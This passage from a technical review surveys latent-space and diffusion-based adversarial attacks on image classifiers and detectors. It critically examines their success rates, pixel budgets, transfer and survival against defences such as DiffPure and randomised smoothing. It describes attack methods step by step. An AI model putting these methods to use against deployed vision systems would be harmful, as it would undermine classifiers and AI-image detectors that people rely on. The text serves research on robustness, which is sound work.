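In the paper's survey, three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures, choosing from a list of classes or "Other". Their majority vote matched the original class for 99.7% of the noise changes and 98.7% of the style changes. Since the workers picked the class themselves, this is much stronger evidence than the two assessors' yes-or-no answers. The altered pictures also looked about as real as StyleGAN's ordinary output. Workers took 70.8% of the style-altered pictures for real photographs, compared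 with 74.7% of the unaltered generated ones.

Poursaeed and colleagues then gave 800 altered pictures of cars and cats to a classifier with a certified defence called randomised smoothing. The defence classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote, which guarantees a stable answer against pixel changes below a certain total length. Accuracy was 63.1% on clean pictures, 37.8% after noise changes and 21.7% after style changes, although the search had targeted a different network. The researchers describe this as breaking the defence. The guarantee still holds, as in Song and colleagues' tests, but it doesn't carry over to large changes that people barely notice. Because the classifier gets more than a third of clean pictures wrong, it is poorly suited to testing whether confident predictions can be overturned.

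After retraining on 100,000 altered pictures and 400,000 clean ones, the scene classifier correctly labelled 81.2% of noise-altered and 76.9% of style-altered test pictures. The original classifier scored 0% on both sets. Accuracy on clean pictures went from 87.7% to 87.6%. The 0% scores suggest that the altered test pictures were found by searching for ones that fooled the original classifier. If so, the new figures don't show how well the retrained classifier would withstand a new search against it.

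### Attributes named in words

Joshi and colleagues needed a slider for every attribute, and each slider needed labelled training pictures. With the system in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), Luo, Wang and colleagues let the tester type the attributes instead. They rely on CLIP, a network that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. Subtracting CLIP's numbers for "a face" from those for "a face with eyeglasses" leaves roughly the meaning of "eyeglasses", and a lookup table converts this into a direction d in StyleGAN's style settings. The edited picture is

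G(s + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)

where s holds the starting settings, every direction has length 1 and each a is the strength of one attribute. A gradient search adjusts only the strengths, within fixed limits, to push the classifier to the opposite answer. Two penalties restrain it. One keeps the overall structure of the picture, and the other keeps the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. When the target is a glasses detector, for example, the search should not simply remove the glasses.

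Luo and colleagues attacked a classifier that judges whether a face looks young. A search over five attributes (bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointed nose) flipped 62% of predictions. The rate rose to 72% when a beard was added to the attributes, 87% with a smile and 91% with lipstick. A longer search reached 93%. For a classifier of big lips, the rate rose from 83% to 95%.

These classifiers were right on only 86% and 74% of real CelebA photographs, and the search reverses the initial prediction whether or not it is correct, so some flips must have corrected a wrong answer. Luo and colleagues print probabilities on their example pictures but do not tabulate starting confidence. High flip rates could serve as indirect evidence of starting confidence for the gender classifier, but not for classifiers this weak.

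Luo and colleagues then tried to repair the classifiers with counterfactual training. In each round, the program edits a batch of generated faces to flip the current classifier's predictions, labels the edited faces with the classifier's answers from before the edit, and trains the classifier on these faces and real photographs. They measure the effect by flip resistance, the share of attacked pictures for which the classifier keeps its original answer.

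| Classifier | Flip resistance, 25 steps: before → after | Flip resistance, 100 steps: before → after | Accuracy on real photographs: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks young | 19.5% → 97.4% | 9.0% → 95.7% | 86.1% → 86.3% |
| Big lips | 14.1% → 99.2% | 5.9% → 88.9% | 74.4% → 75.4% |

The improvement is very large and does not reduce accuracy, but it may not extend to other kinds of edit, since the test uses the same kind as the training. For the retrained big-lips classifier, increasing the attack from 25 steps to 100 raised the share of flipped pictures from 0.8% to 11.1%, so an even longer attack might flip more.

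### Finding the feature behind a confident answer

A pixel attack can change a prediction, but the pattern it adds to the image usually means nothing to a person. If giving someone a fringe flips an age classifier's prediction, however, the tester has reason to suspect that the classifier was relying on the fringe.

Luo and colleagues tested their system on a classifier with a planted weakness. They trained the classifier on faces of 10,000 young people with bangs and 10,000 older people without, but only 100 young people without bangs and 100 older people with them. The system changed one attribute at a time and recorded the average change in the classifier's probability. Changing the bangs had the largest effect, as expected, and a second image editor trained on labelled attributes gave the same result.

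Of the 10,100 people with bangs in that training set, 99% are young. A classifier that looked only at bangs could report 99% confidence that each of them is young, and it would be right 99% of the time on pictures like its training data. Its confidence would accurately reflect the correlation between age and hairstyle, but changing a person's hairstyle would be enough to reverse the prediction.

The diagnosis is reliable only to the extent that each edit changes one attribute at a time. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a classifier that relied on a misleading cue. A single edit from an older method changed hair colour, gender and makeup together, so the flip could not be attributed to any one of them. The newer method separates the directions and tries them in turn. The paper also warns that an edit may work by adding a meaningless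 pattern that happens to fool several classifiers at once, in which case the named attribute did not cause the flip. One check is to train on the edited pictures and see whether accuracy improves, because a meaningless pattern would not improve it. By that standard, the gains of 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points in Luo and colleagues' table are only mild support.

### When the edit changes the correct answer

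An age classifier relies only on appearance, and a beard may make a man look older. If the search adds a beard and the label changes from "young" to "not young", people might well agree with the new label. The same concern applies to Joshi and colleagues, who included a moustache among the attributes in their AttGAN attacks on the gender classifier. They describe their edited faces as natural and acknowledge that attributes are hard to separate, but they report no survey of how people would label them.

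Poursaeed and colleagues ran a survey with excellent results, but it covered only scenes, cars and cats. For faces, they observe that the search removed men's beards and made some women look more masculine. If a gender classifier changes its prediction after such edits, the new prediction may be correct.

Luo and colleagues have two answers to the objection. The first is the penalty for changing the attribute under test, which would discourage adding a beard if CLIP rated the face as older with it. This depends on CLIP's ratings, and they simply assume that CLIP is unbiased. The second is a survey of 34 people, who saw original and edited pictures and said whether the correct label was still the same. Agreement was 91% to 94% for human faces and 88% to 90% for animals. If the survey pictures were typical, changes in the correct label can explain only a minority of the flips. I would trust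 this more if the participants had labelled the pictures without being asked to agree, and if the results were broken down by attribute, since a beard and a pale complexion carry quite different risks of changing the correct label.

The success rate also depended on the size of the edits. A variant of the search that kept pictures closer to the originals flipped 50% of the age predictions instead of 67%. The pictures' similarity to the originals was 0.81 instead of 0.57, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

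Another response is to avoid doubtful edits. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares its method with a baseline that changed the classifier's prediction by adding facial hair to women's faces. The new method barely changes such faces because women with facial hair are rare in the training data. When used to make a face more male, it kept the hair length and removed the makeup, following the correlations in the dataset. This makes the images more believable, but the tester doesn't learn how the classifier treats women who have facial hair.

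## Diffusion-model latents against pixel changes on the same photographs

In March 2026, Shaar and colleagues made a fair comparison of latent-space and pixel-space attacks by running both on the same photographs and testing the results on the same classifiers. Their latent-space method, the Latent Transfer Attack, searches the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. This autoencoder can encode and roughly reproduce almost any photograph, whereas a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms has no good code for a photograph of a goldfish.

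As the two-pixel classifier showed, restricting the directions in which an attacker can move never reduces the smallest pixel change needed to flip a prediction, so a latent-space attack can't beat the best possible pixel attack on that measure. Its advantages have to be that its pictures look more natural, also fool classifiers the attacker has never seen, or still work after someone has resized or cleaned them.

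### How the Latent Transfer Attack works

The attacker has the gradients of a surrogate classifier f and sends no queries to the real targets. The encoder turns a photograph x, at 256 × 256 pixels, into a code z₀. The search starts there and changes the code z to minimise

−average of loss(f(t(D(z))), y) + λ × average of max(|D(z) − x| − ε, 0)

D is the decoder, y is the correct label and t is a random resizing and cropping. The first term falls as the surrogate gets worse at recognising the picture. The second penalises pixel changes beyond ε, here 16/255. This is a soft limit, which the search may exceed if doing so lowers the first term enough to outweigh the penalty.

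The attacker resizes the picture randomly because the decoder produces 256 × 256 pictures, most ImageNet classifiers expect 224 × 224, and an attack tuned to one way of shrinking the picture may fail with another. At each of 150 steps, the attacker makes four copies of the decoded picture with random sizes, resizing methods and slightly shifted crops, and averages the loss over them. Every ten steps, the attacker also blurs the accumulated change in the code, z − z₀, because isolated spikes in the code tend to become visible blemishes.

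### Success on classifiers the attacker has not seen

Shaar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, three surrogates and nine target classifiers. Five targets are convolutional networks, which combine small neighbourhoods of pixels layer by layer, and four are vision transformers or close relatives, which compare distant patches directly. Six pixel attacks served as baselines. The strongest were P2FA, BFA and ILPD, which disturb the surrogate's internal features as well as its output.

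Averaged over all nine classifiers, the latent attack succeeded 89.9%, 92.4% and 98.4% of the time, depending on the surrogate. The best pixel attacks scored 83.4%, 90.6% and 79.3%. These averages include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The next table excludes the surrogate and separates the two kinds of target. Each pixel figure is for whichever pixel attack had the highest average in that group.

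| Surrogate | Unseen convolutional networks: latent | Unseen convolutional networks: best pixel attack | Transformers: latent | Transformers: best pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 91.2% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| VGG-16 | 99.3% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 63.8% |

With either ResNet as the surrogate, a pixel attack did better on the other convolutional networks, and the latent attack's overall lead came entirely from the transformers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the latent attack led by a wide margin on every target. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 relies on simpler, more generic features that other classifiers share. The latent attack also changed the pictures most when VGG-16 was the surrogate, which may matter as much.

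### The pixel budgets were not equal

The paper's measurements of image quality show that the latent attack overspent its budget. One of them is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which is higher when two pictures are closer. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it equals

−20 × log₁₀(root-mean-square change per pixel value).

If no pixel value moves by more than 16/255, the PSNR can't fall below 24.05 decibels. The latent attack averaged 22.3, 22.0 and 18.8 for the three surrogates, so many of its pictures must have exceeded that limit. A PSNR of 18.8 corresponds to a typical change of about 29/255. All the pixel attacks averaged between 24.9 and 27.8.

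Much of the excess pixel change occurs before the attack begins. Encoding and decoding a photograph, with no search, gives a PSNR of 26.0, or a typical change of about 13/255. P2FA's attacked images, at 26.9 with the ResNet-50 surrogate, are closer to the originals in pixel values than the autoencoder's unattacked reconstructions are. This also explains why the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when Shaar and colleagues varied ε from 4/255 to 32/255. Reconstruction alone already exceeds a limit of 4/255, so the experiment mostly shows that the penalty has little influence, although they interpret it as evidence that smaller budgets give comparable transfer.

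Blurring limits the size of the change more than the penalty does. With neither, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, at a PSNR of 19.3. Blurring alone lowered the success rate to 90.3% and raised the PSNR to 22.1. None of the tested versions stayed as close to the originals as the best pixel attacks did, so the paper can't show which kind of attack transfers better for equal pixel changes.

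Pixel change is arguably the wrong measure for an attack meant to make natural-looking changes, so eight people looked at single pictures and said whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean photographs original, but only 19.0% of the latent attack's pictures, compared with 19.2% for the pixel attack GI-FGSM and 11.5% for P2FA. DiffAttack, an older diffusion-based attack, did far better, at 57.0%. The latent attack was thus about as easy to spot as pixel noise. The participants were not asked what the pictures showed, so the study did not test whether the correct label still applied.

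### Low frequencies as an explanation

Shaar and colleagues attribute the transfer to spatial frequency, which is low for gradual changes in brightness across a picture and high for fine grain. For 100 photographs, they subtracted the original from the attacked version and measured how much of the difference lay at each frequency. The latent attack's changes were concentrated at low frequencies, while the pixel attacks' changes extended further into high ones. Classifiers may differ in how they use fine texture but all rely on broad shapes, in which case a low-frequency change should fool more of them.

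Two experiments count against the simple version of this explanation. The first is the blurring itself, which removes more of the fine variation from the code as it gets stronger. Average success fell from 97.8% at the weakest setting to 82.3% at the strongest. The second is in *IDATA*, where Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) split a diffusion code into coarse and fine components and allowed the attack to change only the coarse one. The pictures looked better, but success on unseen classifiers fell from 67.1% to 64.4%, though Pan and colleagues present the restriction as a way to improve transfer. Neither experiment rules the explanation out, because both restrict frequencies in the code rather than in the picture, and both also make the change smaller. A direct test would filter a pixel attack to the same frequencies and size as the latent one and then compare their transfer.

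### Pictures that someone cleans before classifying

Defenders often process a picture before classifying it. HGD and NRP are networks trained to remove an attacker's changes. DiffPure adds some noise to the picture and removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope that this also removes the attack. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote. The table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, again with the best pixel attack for each row.

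| Defence | Latent Transfer Attack | Best pixel attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.6% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| HGD | 91.3% | 77.4% | 38.5% |
| NRP | 77.3% | 57.7% | 47.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 64.1% | 32.9% | 40.6% |
| DiffPure | 63.9% | 29.4% | 35.5% |

The latent attack scores highest in every row, with its largest leads against randomised smoothing and DiffPure. The pixel attacks' scores, though low, may still overstate how well they work. All six scored between 41% and 45% against adversarial training, which suggests that much of their apparent success comes from photographs that the defended classifiers get wrong even without an attack.

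The latent-space images had larger pixel changes, which are presumably harder to remove. The attacker also optimised them to survive resizing and cropping, and it isn't clear that every baseline was optimised in the same way. Shaar and colleagues tested how much the resizing contributes against undefended classifiers, but not against defended ones.

Pan and colleagues attacked one classifier directly, using its own gradients, then cleaned the pictures and gave them back to the same classifier. Because the attacks didn't have to transfer to another model, the drop in success rate measures only how well they survive cleaning. With DiffPure, the success rates of two pixel attacks fell by 52 and 42 percentage points from 100%. DiffAttack's rate fell by 14 points from 83%, and the rate for Pan and colleagues' own attack fell by 7 points from 96%. The pixel attack that fell by 42 points had visibly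 damaged its pictures, so a large change isn't enough for an attack to survive cleaning.

A diffusion model may not be necessary either. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own diffusion attack, HAM, alongside Natural Color Fool, which only alters colours. With DiffPure in place, HAM succeeded 83.9% of the time and the colour attack 84.1%. Denoisers aren't designed to undo a colour change across a whole region. The colour attack did much worse against the other defences. Against HGD, for example, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 70% for HAM.

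### Diffusion attacks from 2023 onwards

Most diffusion attacks disturb the denoising process, whereas the Latent Transfer Attack uses only the autoencoder. AdvDiffuser (2023) adds small gradient-based changes while the diffusion model removes noise from a picture. The Adversarial Content Attack and DiffAttack, from the same year, start from a photograph instead. Wang and colleagues describe the common method as running the denoising backwards to find a noisy code that leads to the photograph, changing that code to raise the classifier's loss, and denoising it again. DiffAttack is also designed to disrupt how the diffusion model matches parts of the picture to the text label, while keeping the picture's layout.

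Changing the code only once leaves the remaining steps uncorrected, so small errors build up. HAM changes the code a little at each of the last 12 denoising steps. After each change, it resets the code's average and spread to match the unattacked photograph's code at the same step, so the diffusion model still receives its usual kind of input. Pan and colleagues' attack, IDATA, changes the code once but much earlier in the denoising. Such an early change normally takes a lot of memory because the gradient has to pass back through every step. Pan and colleagues made each step exactly reversible, so the program can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, which cut memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

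In both papers, as with the Latent Transfer Attack, the latent attack's advantage over pixel attacks depends on the target classifier. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, HAM succeeded on average 75.8% of the time on three other convolutional networks, and a pixel attack called DIM 76.7%. On four transformers, HAM reached 60.2% and DIM only 24.5%. Architecture alone may not explain the difference, because Pan and colleagues found similar results to those on transformers when they tested ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. The same kind of pixel attack succeeded on it 26.4% of the time and IDATA 62.2%. On photographs of birds and cars, where every classifier was an older convolutional network, DiffAttack's lead over the better of two pixel attacks ranged from slightly below zero to about 13 points.

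These papers compare new diffusion attacks with old pixel attacks such as DIM, which dates from 2019. Using adversarial images made on ResNet-50 to attack the transformer ViT-B, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 19.9% for DIM and 49.7% for DiffAttack. Shaar and colleagues measured 49.5% on the same pair of models for BFA, a much newer pixel attack. The two studies used different photographs and settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that better pixel attacks have closed most of the gap. In Shaar and colleagues' test with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack had the lowest average success rate of all eight attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, likewise finds that DiffAttack's emphasis on invisible changes reduces its success on other models, especially convolutional ones.

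DiffAttack's scores also vary considerably between papers. Shaar and colleagues measured 51.5% for transfer from ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2, while Pan and colleagues got about 77%, as did Wang and colleagues. A ten-point difference between attacks tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is stronger.

Success rates in this literature would also be above zero without any attack, because an attack counts as successful whenever the final label is wrong. Wang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both report results for unaltered photographs, of which ResNet-50 misclassified 7.3% and a network called Mixer-L 23.5%. HAM's 64.2% success rate against Mixer-L therefore includes many photographs that were already misclassified. If all of those stayed wrong, HAM changed the answer for only 53% of the photographs that Mixer-L had classified correctly.

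### Attackers who can query the target

An attacker who can query the target classifier can search for errors directly instead of relying on transfer. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, assume that the attacker learns only whether the label is wrong. Their attack, AdvDiffEdit, adds random noise to a photograph's code and checks whether the denoised picture would be misclassified. Because full denoising is slow, it runs this check on a quick one-step estimate of the result. If none of 50 noise patterns works, the attack adds more noise. If one does, the attack adjusts the pattern to bring the estimate closer to the original photograph, runs the full denoising and checks the label again. If full denoising has undone the error, the attack starts another round with less noise. The procedure takes about 1,000 queries per photograph.

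Wang and Cullina used straight-line distance to compare the sizes of the pixel changes with those from two pixel attacks that also use only the classifier's labels.

| Attack | After about 1,000 queries | After 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 79.6 | 40.9 |
| HopSkipJump | 71.4 | 10.9 |
| AdvDiffEdit | 62.1 | Stops at its first success |

AdvDiffEdit made the smallest changes at 1,000 queries. Diffusion edits give the attacker useful directions to try first, while a pixel search with so few queries is still far from the smallest change that exists. With 20,000 queries, the pixel search HopSkipJump found changes less than a fifth as large. These results are consistent with the argument that a latent search can't find the smallest change, because that argument doesn't limit the number of queries.

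Wang and Cullina then tested the pictures made against ResNet-50 on three other classifiers. AdvDiffEdit's pictures fooled them 59.5% of the time, HopSkipJump's 7.1% and the Boundary Attack's 8.2%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same three architectures misclassified 7.8% of clean photographs on average, so the two pixel attacks had hardly transferred at all. This is to be expected, because both use their queries to move the picture as close as possible to ResNet-50's own decision boundary. Their pictures for this test came from 5,000 and 20,000 queries, by which time the changes had shrunk. A fairer test would have compared pictures with equally large changes.

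AdvDiffEdit also needs a lot of noise. When Wang and Cullina capped the noise at 30% of the diffusion model's full schedule, the attack succeeded on 5.6% of photographs. The rate was 35.5% with a cap of 40%, 75.4% at 50% and 97.3% at 60%. More noise lets the diffusion model redraw the subject more freely. Wang and Cullina acknowledge that high levels cause the meaning to drift, but they didn't ask people to label the results. If a redrawn animal looks like another species, every good classifier should change its answer, and the attack will appear to transfer very well.

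In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the attacker the target classifier's probabilities as well. They applied six query-based attacks designed for pixels to the latent code after each denoising step. The search always pushes towards the class currently ranked second, rather than one chosen at the start. With 720 queries per photograph, the average accuracy of eleven classifiers fell to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer-based attack. The pictures also scored better for realism.

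One version also uses the diffusion model to steer the image towards the runner-up class, which lowered classifier accuracy by a further 4 to 15 points. Chen and colleagues warn that this can add features of that class to the picture, and they offer a gentler alternative that slightly alters the text prompt's embedding instead.

### What the comparisons held equal

| Comparison with pixel attacks | Size of pixel change | Queries to the target | Access |
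|---|---|---|---|
| Shaar and colleagues | Unequal: larger for the latent attack | Equal: none | Equal: one surrogate's gradients |
| Pan and colleagues | No common limit | Equal: none | Equal: one surrogate's gradients |
| Wang and colleagues | No common limit | Equal: none | Equal: one surrogate's gradients |
| Wang and Cullina, distance | Measured as the result | Equal: about 1,000 | Equal: label only |
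| Wang and Cullina, transfer | No common limit | Unequal: about 1,000 against 5,000 or 20,000 | Equal: label only |
| Chen and colleagues | No common limit | Unequal: 720 against none | Unequal: the target's probabilities against a surrogate's gradients |

None of these comparisons holds the pixel change, the number of queries and the attacker's access constant at the same time. But the evidence that diffusion-latent attacks survive preprocessing is fairly strong, because several papers report it with different attacks and defences, and Pan and colleagues separate survival from transfer. The attacks probably survive because their changes are smooth and fit the picture's content, which the colour attack also achieves to some extent without a diffusion model.

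Latent attacks transfer better than pixel attacks when the target network differs greatly from the surrogate, but good pixel attacks match or beat them when the two networks are similar. Nobody has compared the two kinds of attack at equal distortion. DiffAttack, HAM and IDATA produce more natural pictures than pixel attacks do, while the Latent Transfer Attack gives up most of that advantage to transfer better. Realism scores don't measure whether an attack changed the picture's correct label.

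These papers average their results over whole sets of photographs, and none of the published figures groups the photographs by starting confidence. However, the Latent Transfer Attack made each of its three surrogates misclassify all 1,000 photographs, including any that started at 99% confidence or more. GI-FGSM and P2FA did the same to ResNet-50, so high confidence gave no protection from either kind of attack when the attacker had the classifier's gradients. Confidence might well matter for targets that the attacker hasn't seen. A photograph classified by a narrow margin may flip on every classifier, while one with a large margin may flip only on the surrogate. Recording each target's confidence in the original photograph would settle this with almost no extra work.

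### Training detectors of AI-generated images

Attacks can also provide training data. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers that label a picture "real" or "AI-generated". Such detectors do well on pictures from the generator they were trained on but often fail on pictures from other generators. A latent-space attack can't change the correct label here, because every picture the generator produces is AI-generated, whatever it shows.

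Zhou and colleagues fixed a prompt such as "photo of a cat" and followed the detector's gradient back through Stable Diffusion to the starting noise. They adjusted the noise for up to 100 steps, stopping when the detector's probability for "AI-generated" fell below 50%. Many attacks needed only about ten steps. The detector had classified the starting pictures as AI-generated, but the paper doesn't tabulate how confident it was. Because the search stops at 50%, the final confidence in "real" may often be only slightly above 50%. The altered pictures matched their prompts as well as the originals did, and the altered noise did not cluster separately from ordinary random noise.

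The researchers collected 6,000 pictures from successful latent attacks and added them to the training data, labelled as AI-generated. They did the same with nine sets of pixel-attacked pictures, covering three kinds of attack at three strengths each, then tested the detectors on real photographs and the output of eight generators. Average accuracy was 79.19% without attacked pictures, between 81.76% and 83.49% with the pixel attacks, and 94.63% with the latent attacks. Training on the latent attacks left about a third as many errors as the best pixel set. Zhou and colleagues argue that pixel noise covers up the faint traces that generators leave in their pictures, whereas pictures from the latent search still contain them. Ilyas and colleagues had also found that training on pairs of codes improved resistance to pixel attacks, even though the training didn't use them.

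Part of the gain over training without attacked pictures comes from a difference in which weights were trained. The 79.19% detector keeps CLIP, a large pretrained network, fixed and trains only a final layer on top. The others also adjust CLIP through a small set of added weights. When Zhou and colleagues used the latent attacks to retrain the final layer alone, accuracy reached only 84.07%. The comparison between latent and pixel attacks is fairer because both used the added weights. It still lacks a control with 6,000 new, unattacked Stable Diffusion pictures, which would show how much of the benefit comes from the search and how much from extra examples.

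Retraining also made the detector harder to attack. The same kind of search succeeded in 75% of attempts against the original detector and 25% against the retrained one, where it needed almost four times as many steps on average. Another detector, based on ResNet-50, benefited much less. Its average accuracy rose from 70.18% to 74.13%, but its accuracy on pictures from the generator it was trained on fell from 99.30% to 84.11%.

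The best detector also recognised 96.78% of the pictures in a new collection that includes output from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3. Every picture in that collection is AI-generated, so a detector that labelled everything "AI-generated" would score 100%. On Chameleon, a collection of real and generated pictures gathered online, the same detector correctly labelled 90% of the real pictures but only 34% of the generated ones.

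## Experiments in which the correct label is known

Zhou and colleagues could be sure that their latent attack preserved the correct label, "AI-generated", because that label applies to everything a generator produces. In most classification tasks, researchers cannot be sure of this. LatentPoison turned straight faces into smiling ones, which changed the correct label. Other experiments determined the correct label by a vote or assumed it was the class that the generator was supposed to draw. Some researchers have therefore invented tasks in which a program can determine the correct class of every picture.

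### Letters with known transformations

FONTS, the artificial dataset in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, contains the letters A to J. According to the paper's supplementary material, Stutz, Hein and Schiele took these letters from 1,000 typefaces and drew each one in 112 random versions, shifted, slanted, resized and rotated by up to 90 degrees either way. This gave 1.12 million pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. The drawing program serves as the generator, so the data manifold is exactly the set of pictures it can draw.

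The on-manifold attack is a latent-space attack that adjusts these transformations until the classifier mislabels the letter. The off-manifold attack is an ordinary pixel-space attack. A mislabeled on-manifold picture counts as an adversarial example only if the original class is still the most probable one for that picture. A slanted A easily meets this condition, but an H turned on its side may not, because it looks much like a capital I with serifs.

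Nobody has such a drawing program for handwritten digits, clothes or celebrity faces, so Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold with VAE-GANs, which are autoencoders trained with a GAN's discriminator. Like Buzhinsky and colleagues, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class to keep the correct label fixed. When they tried a single generator for all the digits, some searches turned one digit into another, even though each latent number could change by at most 0.1. Training a classifier on those pictures made it slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

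For each letter altered by a pixel attack, Stutz and colleagues also searched for the closest picture that the drawing program could make. It was usually very close to the original letter, so the attack had moved almost straight off the manifold. They explain this by the fact that training brings the loss close to zero all along the manifold. Small steps along the manifold therefore hardly change the loss, and the direction in which the loss rises fastest must point away from it. A loss near zero means a confidence near 1 in the correct class, so the explanation fits best where the classifier is both confident and correct.

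Their main claim is that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. Such a picture could have appeared in the test set with the same correct label, so the attacker has only found a mistake that the classifier would have made anyway. The claim predicts that a classifier with fewer test errors should be harder to attack on the manifold. To test this, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. As the training set grew, test error and the on-manifold success rate both fell, while the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed. The paper plots these rates without stating the figures, and it doesn't report the classifiers' confidence before the attacks.

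The link holds for several kinds of network and attack, but a low test error doesn't make on-manifold errors hard to find. On handwritten digits, where test error was a few per cent, a latent version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which penalises large changes instead of forbidding them, still succeeded roughly half the time. Test error measures how much of the manifold the classifier gets wrong, but an attacker needs only one error close to the original picture. If the errors lie in small, scattered patches, 2% of the manifold may be enough to put one near most pictures.

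### Curves whose label a program can compute

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, object that using a separate generator for each class leaves out the true boundary between the classes. Some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable, and misclassifying one of those is more excusable than misclassifying a clear 7. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of error in an experiment that leaves out the boundary.

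Their own dataset, Squiggles, includes the boundary. Each picture shows one curve, and the classifier predicts whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they analyse most, a code of 1,200 numbers determines the curve's shape. A program computes 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws the result at 60 × 60 pixels. It can do this for any code, so the researchers can recompute the correct label after every attack.

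They can also estimate how far each picture is from the true boundary. They move its code in the direction that should change the label, trying nine step sizes that double from 0.01875 to 4.8, and record the smallest one that changes the true label. The direction comes from a second classifier, trained on curves of another type so that it is less likely to share the errors of the classifier under study. The estimate is an upper limit on the distance, since a better direction might reach the boundary in a smaller step.

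Learning this seemingly easy task takes a great deal of data. The classifier got 10.65% of test pictures wrong when trained on about 33,000 pictures, 2.05% when trained on about 2 million, and 1.25% when trained on 66 million, about 55 times the size of ImageNet. Of the pictures that the classifier trained on 66 million got wrong, 53% lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of all test pictures.

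Kindermans and Staats then attacked the classifier trained on 66 million pictures. The most damaging latent attack, with a step of 0.075, lowered its accuracy only from 98.75% to 94.8%. The newly misclassified pictures were closer to the true boundary than typical pictures, though not as close as the ordinary errors, and they also looked ambiguous to people. A pixel attack of length 0.15 lowered accuracy to 12.86%. Spread evenly, an attack of that length changes each pixel by 0.25% of the brightness range, which is very hard to see. The pixel attack worked on easy and difficult curves alike, so many of the pictures it caused the classifier to get wrong show curves that clearly cross themselves.

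The attack caused fewer errors when larger latent steps were allowed. A perfect search would find at least as many, because a larger limit also allows every smaller step. The attack pushes the classifier away from the original label without checking whether the true label has changed. A long step often carries the curve across both the classifier's boundary and the true one, so the classifier's new answer is correct. An attack that checked the true label at each step might find more errors, so 94.8% may somewhat overstate the classifier's robustness.

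Kindermans and Staats next trained a classifier on pictures with random noise added to every pixel. This widens the set of pictures the classifier has learned to handle, so pictures with the attack's small pixel changes now fall well inside it. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors again lay close to the true boundary. The researchers conclude that leaving the manifold explains 92% of the successful pixel attacks. This is plausible, but noise training may also help in other ways, such as by making the classifier's scores change more gradually.

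The remedy works less well on larger pictures. At 120 × 120 pixels, the noise-trained classifier was 88.52% accurate under a pixel attack with the same change per pixel. The latent attack became even weaker, and the classifier trained without noise still got 98.62% right against it. Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to need more and more data as pictures get larger. They also found a few on-manifold errors far from the true boundary, so closeness to the other class can't explain them.

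If this classifier's confidence is lower near the true boundary, a latent attack should mostly overturn predictions that already had low confidence. The paper doesn't report confidence, so this is untested, although the program could have recorded each curve's confidence score and distance to the boundary.

### Approximate manifolds for real pictures

For photographs, researchers have to go back to learned generators. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked how much of a classifier's weakness comes from on-manifold errors. They encoded each picture, searched nearby codes with projected gradient descent, and used generators conditioned on the picture's class to keep the label the same. They also trained classifiers adversarially with each kind of attack. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy.

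| Images | Attacks used in training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | None | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Pixel | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| Handwritten digits | Latent | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Both | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
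| CIFAR-10 | Latent | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | None | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Pixel | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | Latent | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | Both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

Training against one kind of attack gave almost no protection from the other. Training against both worked very well for digits but only partly for photographs. According to the abstract, on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold (pixel) attacks on both ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. This held for CIFAR-10, but for digits and ImageNet the pixel attack was slightly stronger against the ordinary classifier.

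If on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors, training on them should also improve accuracy on clean pictures. It raised that accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet, made no real difference on digits, and lowered it by 13 points on CIFAR-10. A poor generator could explain the fall, because the classifier would then be training on pictures unlike any in the test set.

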